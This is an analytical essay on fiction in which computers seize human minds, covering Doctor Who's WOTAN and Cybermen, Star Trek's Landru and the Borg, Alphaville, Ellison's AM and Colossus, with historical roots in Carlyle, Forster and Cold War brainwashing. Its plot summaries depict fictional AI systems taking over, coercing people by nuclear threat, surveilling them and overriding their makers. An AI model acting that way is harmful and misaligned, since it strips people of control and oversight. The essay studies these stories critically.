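# Stories in which networked computers take over human minds, and what they teach people to expect of AI

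## What kind of story is this, and where did its ingredients come from?

In the summer of 1966 the BBC series *Doctor Who* ran a four-part serial, *The War Machines*, about WOTAN, a computer at the top of London's new Post Office Tower. WOTAN takes control of the people who work around it, then uses the telephone to take control of people elsewhere in the city. A young woman named Dodo takes a call in a nightclub. According to Tardis Wiki's *The War Machines (TV story)*, she then goes to the office of the scientist in charge of WOTAN and is ordered to bring in her friend the Doctor so that the computer can control him too. WOTAN recruits a force of skilled labourers the same way.

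Films, novels, television series and games have told many such stories since, and researchers have asked whether they shape what people expect of real AI. Critics usually call them mind-control stories, but that label also covers stories about hypnotists, cults and governments. The narrower term used here, *mind capture*, covers any plot in which a machine gains control of human minds or absorbs them.

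Mind capture is one fictional form of *AI takeover*, an event or process in which AI systems gain lasting control over decisions that people used to make. The more familiar form is the robot uprising, in which machines fight people from outside, usually with weapons. Kanta Dihal, a scholar of AI in fiction, finds "much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools" behind the uprising story (quoted in Henrickson, 2020, a review of the essay collection *AI Narratives*). The uprising is a slave revolt with machines in place of the slaves, and the word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour. In mind capture, people become the tools and the machine uses them. Defenders can shoot at a robot, but a captured person may be a friend who seems perfectly well. A story can include both forms. In *The War Machines*, WOTAN's captives build the armed robots that give the serial its name.

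### Four routes

The stories fall roughly into four groups, according to how the machine gains control of people. This is a working division for this report, not one that critics share.

- A *command signal* is a sound, image or transmission that makes whoever receives it obey the machine. WOTAN's telephone call is one.
- *Assimilation* means altering people, body and mind, so that they become parts of a machine collective. The Borg of *Star Trek* do this to their captives with implants.
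- *Enclosure* means keeping minds inside a computer or a simulated world, with or without their bodies. In *The Matrix* (1999) most of humanity lies in pods and experiences an ordinary life that computers generate. Where the body drops out altogether, the story usually relies on *mind uploading*, the hypothetical copying or moving of a person's mind into a computer.
- *Steering* means directing people through persuasion, information, rewards or an implant while they go on living in the ordinary world. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), supercomputers run the world economy and quietly move their opponents out of positions of influence.

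Some stories combine two methods of control. When the Borg assimilate captives, they alter their bodies and then keep directing them over a permanent link.

The stories also differ in how much *machine agency* they depict, meaning a machine's capacity to pursue goals through its own choice of actions. WOTAN has full agency. The official Doctor Who website describes it as a problem-solving computer that "decides that it should rule the world". According to Television Heaven's *The War Machines*, the self-aware computer with that ambition was already a stock figure in science fiction. The agency of Asimov's Machines is less obvious. They keep the economy free of shortages, famine and unemployment, as Deseret News (2026) summarises the story, and the plot begins when they seem to make mistakes. The reader learns only late that these were deliberate choices, made as part of the Machines' own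 plan.

A *group mind* is several minds linked into one consciousness or one will. Olaf Stapledon used the phrase in his novel *Last and First Men* (1930), well before electronic computers existed. Some group minds have a queen or a central brain that commands the rest. In others the members decide more or less as equals, and joining one of these is different from being controlled, even if both look alike from outside.

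### Society as a machine

Most of the ingredients of these plots existed before the 1960s. The oldest is the picture of society as a machine with people as its parts. In *Machine Visions*, Slocombe (2020) traces that picture from 1829 to present-day arguments about surveillance. Slocombe argues that twentieth-century stories about AI, especially AI without a humanlike body, fitted a way of seeing society that people already had.

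The 1829 text is *Signs of the Times*, an essay by the Scottish writer Thomas Carlyle, who names the period the Mechanical Age. He complains about looms and steam engines, but he is more troubled that people have begun to run education, religion and science by procedure. Anyone with a truth to tell, he says, must first call a public meeting, appoint committees and issue a prospectus. The habit then spreads to how people think and feel, until they are "mechanical in head and in heart, as well as in hand." Carlyle observes that his contemporaries speak of government as "the Machine of Society", a great wheel to which all the private wheels must adapt their movements. He accepts the metaphor but worries that people have forgotten it is one, and neglect whatever in government is not mechanical.

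In the essay, people take on mechanical habits because everything they want to get done now has to pass through an organisation. There is no thinking machine, and no one is captured. Later fiction put an intelligence at the centre of this arrangement. In *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans*, Davidson concludes from Slocombe's examples that the more control an AI mastermind gains, the more it needs a society organised by code, and people become interchangeable components.

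By 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, believed that a sort of governing machine was already at work on both sides of the Cold War. He meant a mechanistic technique rather than a device, one suited to "a machine-like group of men" who made policy. The literary scholar Gerry Canavan opens an article with Wiener's remark and goes on to treat the artificial minds of Cold War science fiction as allegories of planned economies and financial markets. If Canavan is right, many fictional computers represented institutions, and their authors may have had no view about what computers would one day do.

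### Forster's Machine

E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) had by then turned the picture into a plot. Forster wrote it in response to H. G. Wells's *A Modern Utopia* (1905), whose faith in technology he thought irrational. According to Aberystwyth University, the story reflects an underlying fear that people who rely too heavily on machines will become "automated" themselves.

Everyone in the story lives alone in an identical underground cell. Buttons bring food, clothing, music, hot baths and literature, and people know thousands of others through a glowing plate without ever touching them. One worldwide system, the Machine, provides all of this. A Central Committee can expel offenders to the surface, where they are expected to die, and the regime kills infants who seem likely to grow too strong. Most people comply without being forced; they dislike direct experience, and in time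 they come to pray to the Machine's instruction manual.

Forster describes precisely how people gradually lose control of the Machine. "No one confessed the Machine was out of hand," he writes of the years before its collapse. Each year, workers know their own duties better and their neighbours' less well, until nobody understands the whole Machine. When the music develops a fault, the main character, Vashti, complains to the repair committee, which promises to forward her complaint to the Central Committee, though that committee accepts no personal complaints. She gets used to the fault, as others get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater. Then the beds fail to appear, and the repair committee admits that the repair system needs repair. Finally the communication system breaks down everywhere at once, and the people underground die with it.

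The story leaves open whether the Machine wants any of this. Vashti's rebellious son Kuno thinks it does. He tells her that it has goals other than ours and would let people die if it could run without them. The narrator is more guarded and speaks of an "invincible pressure" that came from no one knew where. Nothing in the plot requires the Machine to have agency. Even the worm-like tubes that drag Kuno back from the surface belong to the repair system, and have just closed the hole through which he got out. The story comes nearest to steering, because the Machine holds people through what it supplies, but possibly no one is doing the steering.

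Forster also has Kuno remark in passing that the hum filling every cell gets into the blood and "may even guide our thoughts". This is an early version of a command signal, fifty-seven years before WOTAN, though Kuno is only guessing and Forster never confirms whether he is right.

### Brainwashing and possession

Carlyle and Forster describe changes that take generations, while plots in which a person changes sides in an afternoon draw more on the Cold War. In September 1950 the American journalist Edward Hunter published an article on what he called "brain-washing", a literal translation of a Chinese phrase. Smithsonian magazine's *The True Story of Brainwashing and How It Shaped America* quotes Hunter as saying the aim was to turn a person into "a living puppet—a human robot" with no outward sign of the change. It later emerged that Hunter was working for the CIA's propaganda wing.

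The idea of brainwashing took hold in 1953, when Americans wanted an explanation for the behavior of their prisoners in the Korean War. Some, including Colonel Frank Schwable, had falsely confessed to spreading anthrax and plague. About 5,000 of the 7,200 prisoners signed confessions or petitioned their government to end the war, and 21 refused to go home.

Researchers who studied the returning men found that torture was a plainer explanation. Their captors had forced them to stand, deprived them of food and sleep, held them in solitary confinement and repeatedly exposed them to propaganda. "They're not sleeper agents, they're just extremely traumatized," the historian Marcia Holmes told the magazine. The CIA searched for a real mind-control technique anyway. From 1953 its MK-ULTRA project tested LSD, hypnotism, sensory deprivation and electroshock, often on people who had not consented.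 The agency later destroyed most of the files, so the record is incomplete, but the literary scholar Timothy Melley concludes that the search produced no mind-control weapon. The research did contribute to a programme that trained American soldiers to withstand torture, and interrogators later used the same methods on detainees at Guantanamo Bay and Abu Ghraib.

The lack of a mechanism did not stop storytellers. In *The history of brainwashing*, Pick shows that Hunter fell back on witchcraft, voodoo and "a magic brew in a test tube" when he had to explain how brainwashing worked. Post-war films used white-coated technicians as the explanation, and a computer could serve just as well. The scare mainly gave storytellers a type of victim, someone who looks normal and keeps old friends while serving the enemy. Dodo is this type of victim when she goes to fetch the Doctor.

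Stories about alien parasites had the same figure. In Robert Heinlein's *The Puppet Masters* (1951), slugs from Titan, a moon of Saturn, attach themselves to people, take over their bodies and learn everything they know, which makes each new host a useful spy. In the film *Invaders from Mars* (1953), Martians turn people into saboteurs with crystals at the base of the skull.

*Cold War Panic and the Korean War Film* traces how the alarm over prisoners of war passed into science fiction horror, with *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956) as the classic case. The dates fit that film better than Heinlein's *The Puppet Masters*, which came out only a year after Hunter's first article and two years before the confessions made brainwashing a national fear. The broader fear of communist infiltration predates the brainwashing scare. In 1946 the US Chamber of Commerce proposed removing communists,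 socialists and liberals from schools, libraries and newspapers. Myths of possession are far older and exist in many cultures. So the brainwashing scare did not create the possession story, though it probably strengthened it and gave it a modern vocabulary.

### Computers and networks by the early 1960s

A slug has to physically reach each host, but a computer can reach people over a telephone line, and real computers already used such lines. From 1958 the American air-defence system SAGE sent radar data to its computers over telephone circuits. A few years later the airline reservation system Sabre connected booking agents in many cities to one central computer. The Post Office Tower was itself a relay station that passed telephone and television traffic by microwave.

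Television Heaven calls WOTAN's connection to the rest of the world "very forward-thinking" for its time. That is fair if it means a general network, since ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, did not link its first computers until 1969. The links of the early 1960s joined particular machines for particular jobs. Those computers filled whole rooms and did what their programs specified. None could hold a conversation or form an ambition, and engineers knew of no signal they could send down a telephone line to make the listener obey.

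## How did computers seize minds in the stories of the 1960s?

Early in 1966 *Doctor Who* had a new producer, Innes Lloyd, and a new story editor, Gerry Davis, who wanted fewer historical adventures and more science fiction set in the present. *The War Machines* began with Davis's idea for a story in which the newly opened Post Office Tower somehow "took over". He also wanted a scientific adviser, but found the ideas of several candidates, including the astronomer Patrick Moore, too tied to real science. Kit Pedler, a University of London academic who liked science fiction, was more flexible. Pedler proposed a rogue computer, and a single meeting produced an outline. Ian Stuart Black wrote the scripts.

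The idea came from a scientist, but Davis preferred him because he was willing to depart from science. Still, the director, Michael Ferguson, took some trouble over the machine, talking to the British computer firm ICT and visiting IBM in Hammersmith before filming.

### WOTAN and the telephone

WOTAN stands for Will Operating Thought ANalogue. Its maker, Professor Brett, is four days away from linking it to other computers. On "C-Day", 16 July (also the date the BBC broadcast the last episode), it will control every computer system in Britain, and later every system in the world. A wall chart at the press conference shows lines from WOTAN to Parliament, the White House, the Kremlin, NATO and Cape Kennedy.

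An American reporter asks whether WOTAN gives its operator a great deal of power. Sir Charles Summer, who is presenting the project, replies that nobody operates WOTAN. It operates itself, he says, and since it has no emotions it has no reason to suppress the truth. When the reporter asks what happens if it decides it can do without people, Summer says he hardly thinks it will come to that. So people have agreed to hand over the world's computers before WOTAN captures anyone, and the serial makes its one serious political point in this scene rather than in the scenes of hypnosis.

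WOTAN begins seizing minds before C-Day. In Tardis Guide's transcript, the first person it captures is Brett, who has felt all day that somebody is watching him. As he leaves the laboratory, something drags him backwards towards the computer, his face goes blank, and he asks it what it wants. Major Green, the Tower's head of security, fights the same pull and loses. Brett then fetches a colleague, Krimpton, from the press conference and tells him that mankind can develop the Earth no further, so people must now serve. Krimpton is still protesting that machines cannot govern man when his resistance gives out.

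All three men are in the room with WOTAN but are not wired to it. WOTAN can also control people by telephone. Green rings the nightclub where Dodo is and plugs the receiver into the computer. She winces at a noise on the line, goes blank and says that she understands. (She has heard a high-pitched hum on and off since visiting the laboratory earlier that day, so WOTAN may already have begun to affect her.) Brett passes on the procedure for recruiting skilled workers, which is to ring them and then switch them through to "thought control". The plan is to take London first, then Washington and Moscow.

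WOTAN's captives keep their skills and much of their manner. Dodo returns to the club and lies fluently about meeting old friends, then tries to lead the Doctor to two men waiting with a bottle and a cloth. Among themselves, though, the captives talk like superiors and subordinates. In a warehouse at Covent Garden, they work on one of the twelve War Machines until they collapse. The door is unguarded because none of them wants to leave. One man stands still, as ordered, while the machine tests its gun on him.

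People can resist WOTAN's control or be freed from it, and the plot depends on this. When the Doctor telephones the Tower, Krimpton switches him through to WOTAN. The Doctor convulses but manages to let go of the handset. Dodo assumes that the call has worked, welcomes him as "one of us" and tells him that construction has started at strategic points in London. The Doctor then frees her with ordinary stage hypnosis. He shines a lamp in her face, has her repeat her name, counts to five and sends her to sleep for two days.

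Polly, Brett's secretary, is a stranger case. WOTAN captures her when she returns to the Tower. At the warehouse she bolts the door to stop Ben, a sailor she met at the club, from escaping, but then she persuades Green to make him work instead of killing him. Later she watches Ben slip out and raises no alarm. When Green demands to know why, she has no idea at first, then says Ben was her friend. Green tells her she is only an instrument, with no friends and no will of her own. She seems to agree, because she reports to the Tower for punishment. WOTAN evidently controls what Polly says and believes about herself, but an old loyalty still affects what she does.

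The Doctor traps a War Machine inside a magnetic field, reprogrammes it and sends it up the Tower, where it fires on WOTAN until the computer explodes. He has predicted that everyone under hypnosis will then return to normal, and Brett does, clutching his head and asking what has been happening. The ten remaining War Machines stop where they are, waiting for orders. But Dodo has already been free for two episodes. Major Green also came round while WOTAN was still running, soon after the army took the warehouse, remembering nothing, and the script never explains why.

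An average of 5.2 million people watched *The War Machines*, more than the previous serial but well below the year before. The BBC's audience research found that many viewers thought the idea preposterous, while others, especially children, enjoyed it and found it frightening. The programme's appreciation score fell with each episode, from 49 to 39. There is little sign in these figures that adults took the story as a forecast, though they don't show how it affected people's ideas about computers.

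### Landru and the Body

"The Return of the Archons", an episode of *Star Trek*, aired on the American network NBC on 9 February 1967. Boris Sobelman wrote the script from a story by Gene Roddenberry, who created the series. The episode's computer has ruled a planet for 6,000 years, while WOTAN controls its captives for only a few days. The episode can therefore show a settled society with its own police, customs and religion, which WOTAN never gets as far as building.

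The starship *Enterprise* visits the planet Beta III to look for the *Archon*, a ship that disappeared there a century earlier. A robed "Lawgiver" touches Lieutenant Sulu with a staff just before the *Enterprise* beams him up. Sulu arrives smiling, talks of paradise and complains that his crewmates are not "of the Body", the inhabitants' name for their society. Captain Kirk leads a second party down. They find people wandering around a nineteenth-century town in what Spock, the science officer, describes as vacant contentment.

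At six o'clock the same people begin to riot. They smash windows, throw stones and attack women, and the "Festival" goes on until six the next morning, when they stop and walk away as if nothing had happened. The synopsis in TrekCore's *The Return of the Archons*, which the site labels official, describes the Festival as the society's only outlet under a tyrannical ruler. That explanation makes sense, but viewers had to work it out themselves. In his scene-by-scene recap for Reactor's *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2015), Keith DeCandido complains that the script never gives a reason for the Festival or mentions it again once it is over.

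The unseen ruler, Landru, controls people in several ways. The Lawgivers pass on his orders in person, and their authority seems to rest on nobody ever having refused. When Kirk refuses, they turn to each other and freeze until new instructions arrive. Spock finds that one of their staffs is a hollow tube with no mechanism, so its power must come from somewhere else. Landru can also summon everyone at once. Everyone in the street stops, picks up rocks and sticks, and slowly advances on the visitors together.

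People who resist go to the absorption chamber, where an operator straps them to a wall and works a control panel. Dr McCoy, the ship's surgeon and Kirk's friend, comes back placid and polite. Kirk asks whether McCoy knows him, and Ludwig, in *There'll Be No Archons Here*, quotes the reply: "We all know one another in Landru." Even Spock, who can join his mind to another person's by touch, cannot get through to McCoy. Later McCoy overhears Kirk and Spock making plans, screams for the Lawgivers and tries to choke Kirk. Every absorbed person is an informer, even while unconscious. Reger, a local man who secretly opposes Landru, warns the party that Landru will trace them through a captured crewman as soon as the man wakes.

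The episode deals more than *The War Machines* with who is to blame for what captives do. Reger's daughter comes home distraught after the Festival, and the ship's sociologist recognises the man who attacked her. According to Ludwig, Reger answers that Landru did it, not that man. Reger means this kindly, but it leaves no one on the planet who can be held responsible for anything.

Some people escape control, as in WOTAN's London. Reger belongs to an underground organised in groups of three, in which each member knows only one other. Another member, Marplon, operates the absorption machine but only pretends to use it on Kirk and Spock. He and Reger take them as far as they dare, and tell them that Landru was a leader who ended a devastating war by returning everyone to a simpler life. In the Hall of Audiences, Kirk and Spock fire through the wall behind Landru's projected image and find a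 computer that the man Landru programmed before he died.

WOTAN overthrows the man who made it, while Landru's computer still carries out its maker's wishes long after anyone could correct them. It is also harder to attack, because it disables the visitors' weapons while its heat beams drag the *Enterprise* out of orbit. Kirk has to argue with it. He says, roughly, that the computer exists to secure the good of the Body, which it takes to mean peace, order and tranquillity. But the Body is a living thing, and life requires creativity, which requires the free choice that the computer has abolished. The computer is therefore killing the Body, and its own purpose obliges it to destroy whatever harms the Body. The computer protests that it has insufficient data, then smokes and blows up.

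DeCandido finds Kirk's argument specious, and it does have a serious flaw. It depends on the claim that a society without creativity is dying, but this one has lasted sixty centuries. A computer that valued only tranquillity could have accepted all of Kirk's facts and carried on. The plot works only if the machine shares Kirk's idea of what life is for without realizing it. DeCandido dates two of *Star Trek*'s worst clichés to this episode, the computer that runs a world and Kirk talking a computer to death.

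Sulu recovers immediately. The Lawgivers are left with nobody to guide them, and Kirk leaves behind the sociologist and a team of advisers. Reactor's recap raises a fair question about who is now in charge of the food and the sewage. No one on Beta III has ever lived without Landru, whereas WOTAN's captives have homes and jobs to go back to after a few days of captivity.

Critics have mostly read the episode as a story about governments. Greene (2016), in *The Prime Question*, treats it as *Star Trek*'s first attempt to address the issues of war and peace that Vietnam raised. In his reading, the Federation, the alliance Kirk serves, stands for individual freedom and progress and uses force only in self-defense, while Beta III has state control, stagnation and aggression. Later episodes reused the pattern, and Greene sees Landru's people as a forerunner of the Borg.

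Greene is less comfortable with how Kirk justifies himself. This is the first episode to mention the Prime Directive, the Federation's rule against interfering with other cultures, and Kirk sets it aside almost at once, arguing that it protects only a "living, growing" culture. Greene connects this to the American myth of the frontier, in which a superior culture expands and brings others its own version of freedom. The literary scholar M. Keith Booker agrees, noting that when the advisers stay to give Beta III a more human culture, they mean one that suits the Federation. He finds Kirk "at his most American" here, treating struggle as the highest virtue and rejecting as dehumanising a utopia that the episode equates with Stalinism.

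The dialogue gives some support to the comparison with Stalin, since Landru calls outsiders an infection and means to wipe out even the people who have seen them. A critic in Eruditorum Press' *You Will Be Assimilated* also finds an echo of Stalinist purges, but doubts that Roddenberry could tell communism from collectivism or from authoritarianism in general. The critic thinks the attack on blind obedience also applies to Starfleet, Kirk's own service. Some *Star Trek* scholars don't accept that the Federation stands for America.

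Michael Corey, a scholar of religion, takes the story more literally. He credits it with showing that Landru could abolish a huge number of evils only by committing a single enormous one, removing free will. His reading explains why the machine's promises are attractive. Landru offers a world without war, disease or crime, and apart from one night of Festival he seems to deliver it.

None of these readings depends on Landru being a computer. He could be a priest or a party secretary until Spock guesses the truth, more than halfway through the episode. Canavan's view that Cold War computers often stood for institutions fits this episode well but *The War Machines* less well, because Pedler started from the idea of a computer going wrong.

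### A network, a dictionary and a torturer

Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1965) predates WOTAN and also centers on a telephone call, but the call doesn't control the people who answer. Satellites have just joined all the world's telephone exchanges into one system. Soon afterwards every telephone on Earth rings, and people who pick up hear only a strange roar. A group of telephone engineers suggest that the system may have become conscious, because it now has about as many switches as a human brain has cells. They think the noise may have been its first cry, like a newborn's.

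Then equipment across the world starts to go wrong, from bank computers to traffic signals. By the time anyone tries to shut down the satellites, it is too late. Clarke's AI network can take over by controlling machinery, without entering anyone's mind, because people have already connected most of what they depend on to it. The takeover may not be intentional, since the engineers compare the network to a baby at play.

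Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* (1965) has almost no machinery. A computer, Alpha 60, governs a city that Godard filmed in modern Paris, and it controls people partly by limiting their vocabulary. Each hotel room contains a "Bible" that is a dictionary, and officials keep replacing it with editions that leave out more words. Residents may say "because" but not "why". Natacha von Braun, whose father designed the computer, does not know what "love" means. The city also controls people by executing those who behave illogically, including a man who wept when his wife died.

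The theory behind this is that people cannot think what they have no word for. George Orwell based Newspeak on the same theory in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). Godard doesn't fully follow it, because Natacha evidently feels something for the visiting secret agent, Lemmy Caution, before she can name it. Caution defeats Alpha 60 by setting it a riddle, in a film released two years before Kirk met Landru. The computer breaks down, and the residents stagger along the walls. Natacha escapes with Caution, and in the last scene she has to find the words "I love you" without his help.

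The machine with the greatest power over its victims is probably AM, in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). The United States, Russia and China each build a giant computer to run a war too complicated for people. One of the computers becomes self-aware, links itself with the others and kills everyone except four men and one woman. It has kept those five in its underground caverns for 109 years to torture them.

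AM controls what they eat and how long they live, and it can alter their bodies and minds. It has made Benny, once a brilliant scientist, into something like an ape. Ted, the narrator, insists that AM has left his own mind alone, but he is so suspicious of the other four that readers have good reason to doubt him. Unlike WOTAN, which needs workers, AM has no use for obedience and wants people it can hate. Its control is also incomplete. In a moment of confusion, Ted and Ellen kill the other three, then Ted kills Ellen, and AM cannot bring the dead back. To avoid losing Ted too, AM turns him into a soft creature that has no mouth and cannot hurt itself.

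### A signal in every shop

Pedler returned to the command signal in *The Invasion*, an eight-part *Doctor Who* serial that ran in November and December 1968 to an average of 6.9 million viewers. He supplied the story and Derrick Sherwin wrote the script. Tobias Vaughn, who runs the electronics company International Electromatics, has secretly allied with the Cybermen, a race of people who replaced their bodies with machinery. The Cybermen plan to send a hypnotic signal from a ship in space through Vaughn's products, which are used all over the world.

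This reaches people more easily than WOTAN's method. WOTAN has to telephone its recruits one by one, while Vaughn's customers buy the receivers and carry them home. But the signal gives no instructions and only incapacitates people so that nobody can resist the invasion. The Doctor protects his friends with small devices that cancel it, and a Russian rocket eventually destroys the transmitting ship.

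The electronics in *The Invasion* only relay a signal and have no aims of their own. The plan belongs to Vaughn and the Cybermen, who intend to betray each other. Vaughn is having a scientist develop a machine that forces emotions on its target, which he plans to use against the Cybermen. A story can therefore include a command signal without any machine agency. *The Invasion* also moves the danger from the government tower to the shops and makes a businessman responsible for it.

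### Colossus, which leaves minds alone

D. F. Jones published his novel *Colossus* in 1966, the same year WOTAN appeared, and Joseph Sargent's film adaptation, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, came out in 1970. In the film, the United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain with its own reactor. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a connection. The two machines begin by exchanging multiplication tables and quickly develop a language no human can follow. When the alarmed governments cut the line, each computer launches a missile at the other side. Colossus gets its connection back in time to stop the missile aimed at Texas, but the one aimed at Siberia destroys an oil field and a town.

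From then on Colossus governs by threat. It orders Soviet agents to kill Guardian's designer and says it will attack Moscow if they refuse, so they shoot him. Colossus does not control their minds, and they know what they are doing, which makes their moral position different from that of the victims in the mind-capture stories. Dodo bears no guilt for luring the Doctor because, in the story's terms, she was not herself, whereas the people who serve Colossus have weighed one death against the destruction of a city.

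Colossus also has to control people who can still think for themselves. It puts its creator, Charles Forbin, under surveillance day and night. Forbin pretends that a colleague, Cleo Markham, is his mistress and persuades the computer to switch off its cameras while they are in bed, where they plot against it. The trick makes sense only because Colossus cannot read minds. It has to watch people, infer their plans and punish them, and it does so effectively. When it discovers that technicians are secretly disarming its missiles, it waits, then detonates two of the missiles, killing thousands, to teach people not to interfere.

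In its last speech, Colossus tells Forbin that people will come to regard it "not only with respect and awe, but with love". Forbin answers, "Never!" WOTAN and Landru gain their captives' devotion within minutes, but Colossus can only predict it, and the film ends without showing whether it is right.

The film did badly, taking about $309,000 at the cinemas that the trade paper *Variety* tracked, against a budget of $2 million. New York critics approved of it on its release, but the far-fetched version of computer rule, in which a machine hypnotises people by telephone, had a much larger audience.

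### What the command signal does for a story

Writers who used a command signal explained carefully how it reached people but said almost nothing about how it controlled their minds. In the 1966 Doctor Who serial *The War Machines*, the telephone made an old idea about possession look like new technology, since viewers knew what a telephone was and the Post Office Tower really did relay calls. The term "thought control" doesn't explain how the signal works, and the scripts borrow the vocabulary of the brainwashing scare instead of explaining it. Ben says that the warehouse workers seem "hypnotised or brainwashed", and an army captain later says much the same.

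Mind control saves a great deal of time in a story, since WOTAN can raise a workforce overnight while Alpha 60 needs a series of dictionaries. It is also cheap to film, because a captured person needs no make-up, only an actor with a blank face and a flat voice. *The War Machines* could afford only one War Machine, so the crew changed the number on it between scenes to make it look like several.

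Victims controlled by a signal are also useless as witnesses. Polly, almost too tired to stand, says that she is happy to work for the machines, and Sulu beams as he describes paradise. In both stories, a friend who knew the captive before has to notice the change. The viewer is meant to trust the friend's memory over what the captive now says. Forbin doesn't need a friend to do this for him, because he says plainly that he hates Colossus.

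Finally, a signal has a source that somebody can switch off. The Doctor destroys WOTAN, Kirk talks Landru's computer into destroying itself, and a rocket hits the Cybermen's ship. Most of the captives then recover, apparently unharmed. All three stories come from television series whose heroes had to return the following week, while Clarke, Ellison and the makers of *Colossus* were free to let their machines win. The happy endings may owe more to the format than to any belief about computers. Landru and WOTAN also each occupy one room, whereas Clarke's network is spread through every telephone exchange in the world, so the engineers who work out what has happened have no single computer to attack.

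## How do stories turn people into parts of a machine collective?

Destroying WOTAN freed its captives because the computer had changed only whom they obeyed. In an assimilation story, the machinery is inside the person, so shutting it down may fail to free anyone, or may kill them all. The two best-known examples are the Cybermen of *Doctor Who* and the Borg of *Star Trek*. Over decades of revising both, writers have changed their minds about what people lose in conversion and whether anyone can recover from it.

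### Spare parts

The Cybermen first appeared on 8 October 1966, twelve weeks after the last episode of *The War Machines*. They also came from Kit Pedler, who this time was worried about medicine. According to Salusbury's *Father of the Cybermen*, Pedler was at his laboratory window in the spring of 1963, daydreaming about silver beings landing at the foot of the Post Office Tower. That evening he and his wife, also a doctor, discussed what would happen to someone with so many artificial parts that they could no longer tell themselves from a machine. Hospitals were then using enormous heart-lung machines, and experts seriously proposed wiring amputees' nerves to machinery.

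Geraghty (2008), in *From Balaclavas to Jumpsuits*, adds that Pedler had a phobia of "dehumanising medicine". He imagined patients giving up their bodies and minds to stay alive, until only logic and the wish to survive were left. Geraghty also mentions the first human heart transplant as background, but that took place in 1967, too late to have inspired the Cybermen. However, a BBC team had visited Pedler in early 1966 for a programme on the subject.

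In *The Tenth Planet*, the Cybermen arrive at a South Pole space base from Mondas, a lost twin of Earth. In TARDIS Guide's transcript of the serial, their spokesman, Krail, explains that his people's lives were getting shorter, so their doctors devised spare parts until they could replace almost the whole body. He says their brains are like human brains, except that they have removed the "weaknesses" people call emotions. Polly, whom WOTAN captured in the earlier serial, is appalled that he will let two astronauts die. Krail replies that people are dying all over her world and she does not care about them.

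In *The Tenth Planet*, the Cybermen's planet, Mondas, is draining Earth's energy, and the Cyberman Krail proposes to take everyone back there. "You will become like us," he promises, with no disease and no need of emotions. According to the synopsis on DoctorWho.tv, the Cybermen set out to convert Earth's population, but in the dialogue Krail offers conversion as a rescue from the disaster Mondas is causing, and he says the Cybermen are interested only in survival. Conversion became a more direct threat in *The Tomb of the Cybermen* (1967), where a Cyber Controller tells his prisoners that they belong to the Cybermen and will be like them.

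The Cybermen of 1966 have separate minds but share a power supply. They talk to each other, the script gives them names, and one of them, Krail, asks his prisoners for their age and occupation. When their planet, Mondas, absorbs too much energy and explodes, every Cyberman on Earth collapses. They also look half human, with cloth faces and bare hands, though the hands are bare only because the costume designer forgot the gloves. The serial never shows a conversion, so it leaves open what a converted person would remember.

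### The earpiece and the steel suit

The 2006 episodes "Rise of the Cybermen" and "The Age of Steel" give the Cybermen a new origin in a parallel London, where a company makes them. John Lumic, the dying owner of Cybus Industries, wants to keep his brain alive in a steel body. His company's main product is an earpiece called the EarPod. Slant Magazine's *Doctor Who Season Two Ep 5 Rise of the Cybermen* describes it as downloading news, lottery numbers and a daily joke straight into the wearer's brain. In one scene, everybody in a busy street stops walking to receive the download, then laughs at the same time.

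People have therefore bought the device that begins their conversion and worn it for years. In TARDIS Guide's transcript of *The Age of Steel*, Lumic sends a command signal through the earpieces across London, and the wearers walk in silence to Battersea Power Station. The Doctor warns his friends not to pull the devices off anyone, because the shock would harm the brain. The second stage takes place in numbered chambers, where blades cut the person up and a machine fits the brain into a metal suit. An artificially grown nervous system runs through the suit, and an "emotional inhibitor" stops the brain feeling anything. By the time the Doctor's party gets inside, the factory has converted 6,500 people.

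Krail calls emotion a weakness, but the Doctor gives a more practical reason for the inhibitor. Without it, a human brain would see what it was living in and go insane. So the person is still there inside the Cyberman. One Cyberman recognises Pete Tyler, who has come to look for his wife, tells him that it used to be her, and has him arrested. When a resistance member's bomb breaks another Cyberman's inhibitor, the woman inside complains of the cold and says her name is Sally Phelan. She thinks it is the night before her wedding.

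Each stage has its own remedy. The Doctor's friends wreck the transmitter on Lumic's airship, and the people still queuing for the chambers wake up, scream and run. Those already in suits need the code that cancels the inhibitor. The Doctor knows the code will probably kill them and asks whether he and his companion could do that, but he sends it anyway. He uses a mobile phone, which fits Lumic's equipment because Cybus has made all its technology compatible. The Cybermen clutch their heads, some explode, and the Doctor says he has given them back their souls.

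Lumic, who made the plan, has always said that he will accept conversion only with his last breath. When an employee smashes his life support, the Cybermen he created decide that he is in pain, ignore his orders and convert him. This is one of the few moments in these stories when machines overrule the person in charge of them, and even these machines have human brains.

### Locutus and the link

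*Star Trek* introduced the Borg in "Q Who", an episode of *The Next Generation* broadcast in May 1989. The writers had been working towards the Borg since the first season, when the episode "Conspiracy" put parasites inside senior Starfleet officers, much as Heinlein's slugs rode their hosts. In "Q Who", individual Borg, called drones, ignore a boarding party that walks around their ship. The visitors find newborn babies already fitted with implants. According to TV Tropes, the Borg at this point want the *Enterprise* for its technology and show little interest in the people aboard.

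That changed in "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990), when the Borg capture Captain Jean-Luc Picard. They surgically fit him with implants and make him their spokesman, Locutus. Every drone immediately gains everything Picard knows about Starfleet's defences, and a single Borg ship uses that knowledge to destroy a whole fleet. This makes him more valuable to the Borg than any piece of technology.

Picard's crew recapture him, and in the account given by Tor.com's *Star Trek* rewatch (2012), the ship's doctor, Beverly Crusher, finds that she could easily remove his implants. But drones are joined by a dense network of signals sent through subspace, the series' faster-than-light medium, and dead drones disintegrate when other Borg take components from them, so cutting Picard off might kill him too. Instead, the android Data connects himself to the collective through Picard and finds its signals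 sorted into groups of commands. The commands for power and defence are protected, so Data uses an unprotected one that tells drones to rest. This puts the entire ship to sleep, and it then destroys itself.

A group mind gains speed by sharing everything, but this also means an enemy who captures one member can reach all the others. In "I Borg" (1992), the crew find an injured young drone, and Picard wants to send him home carrying what Memory Alpha's *I Borg (episode)* describes as an invasive program, a slow-acting virus that would destroy the whole collective.

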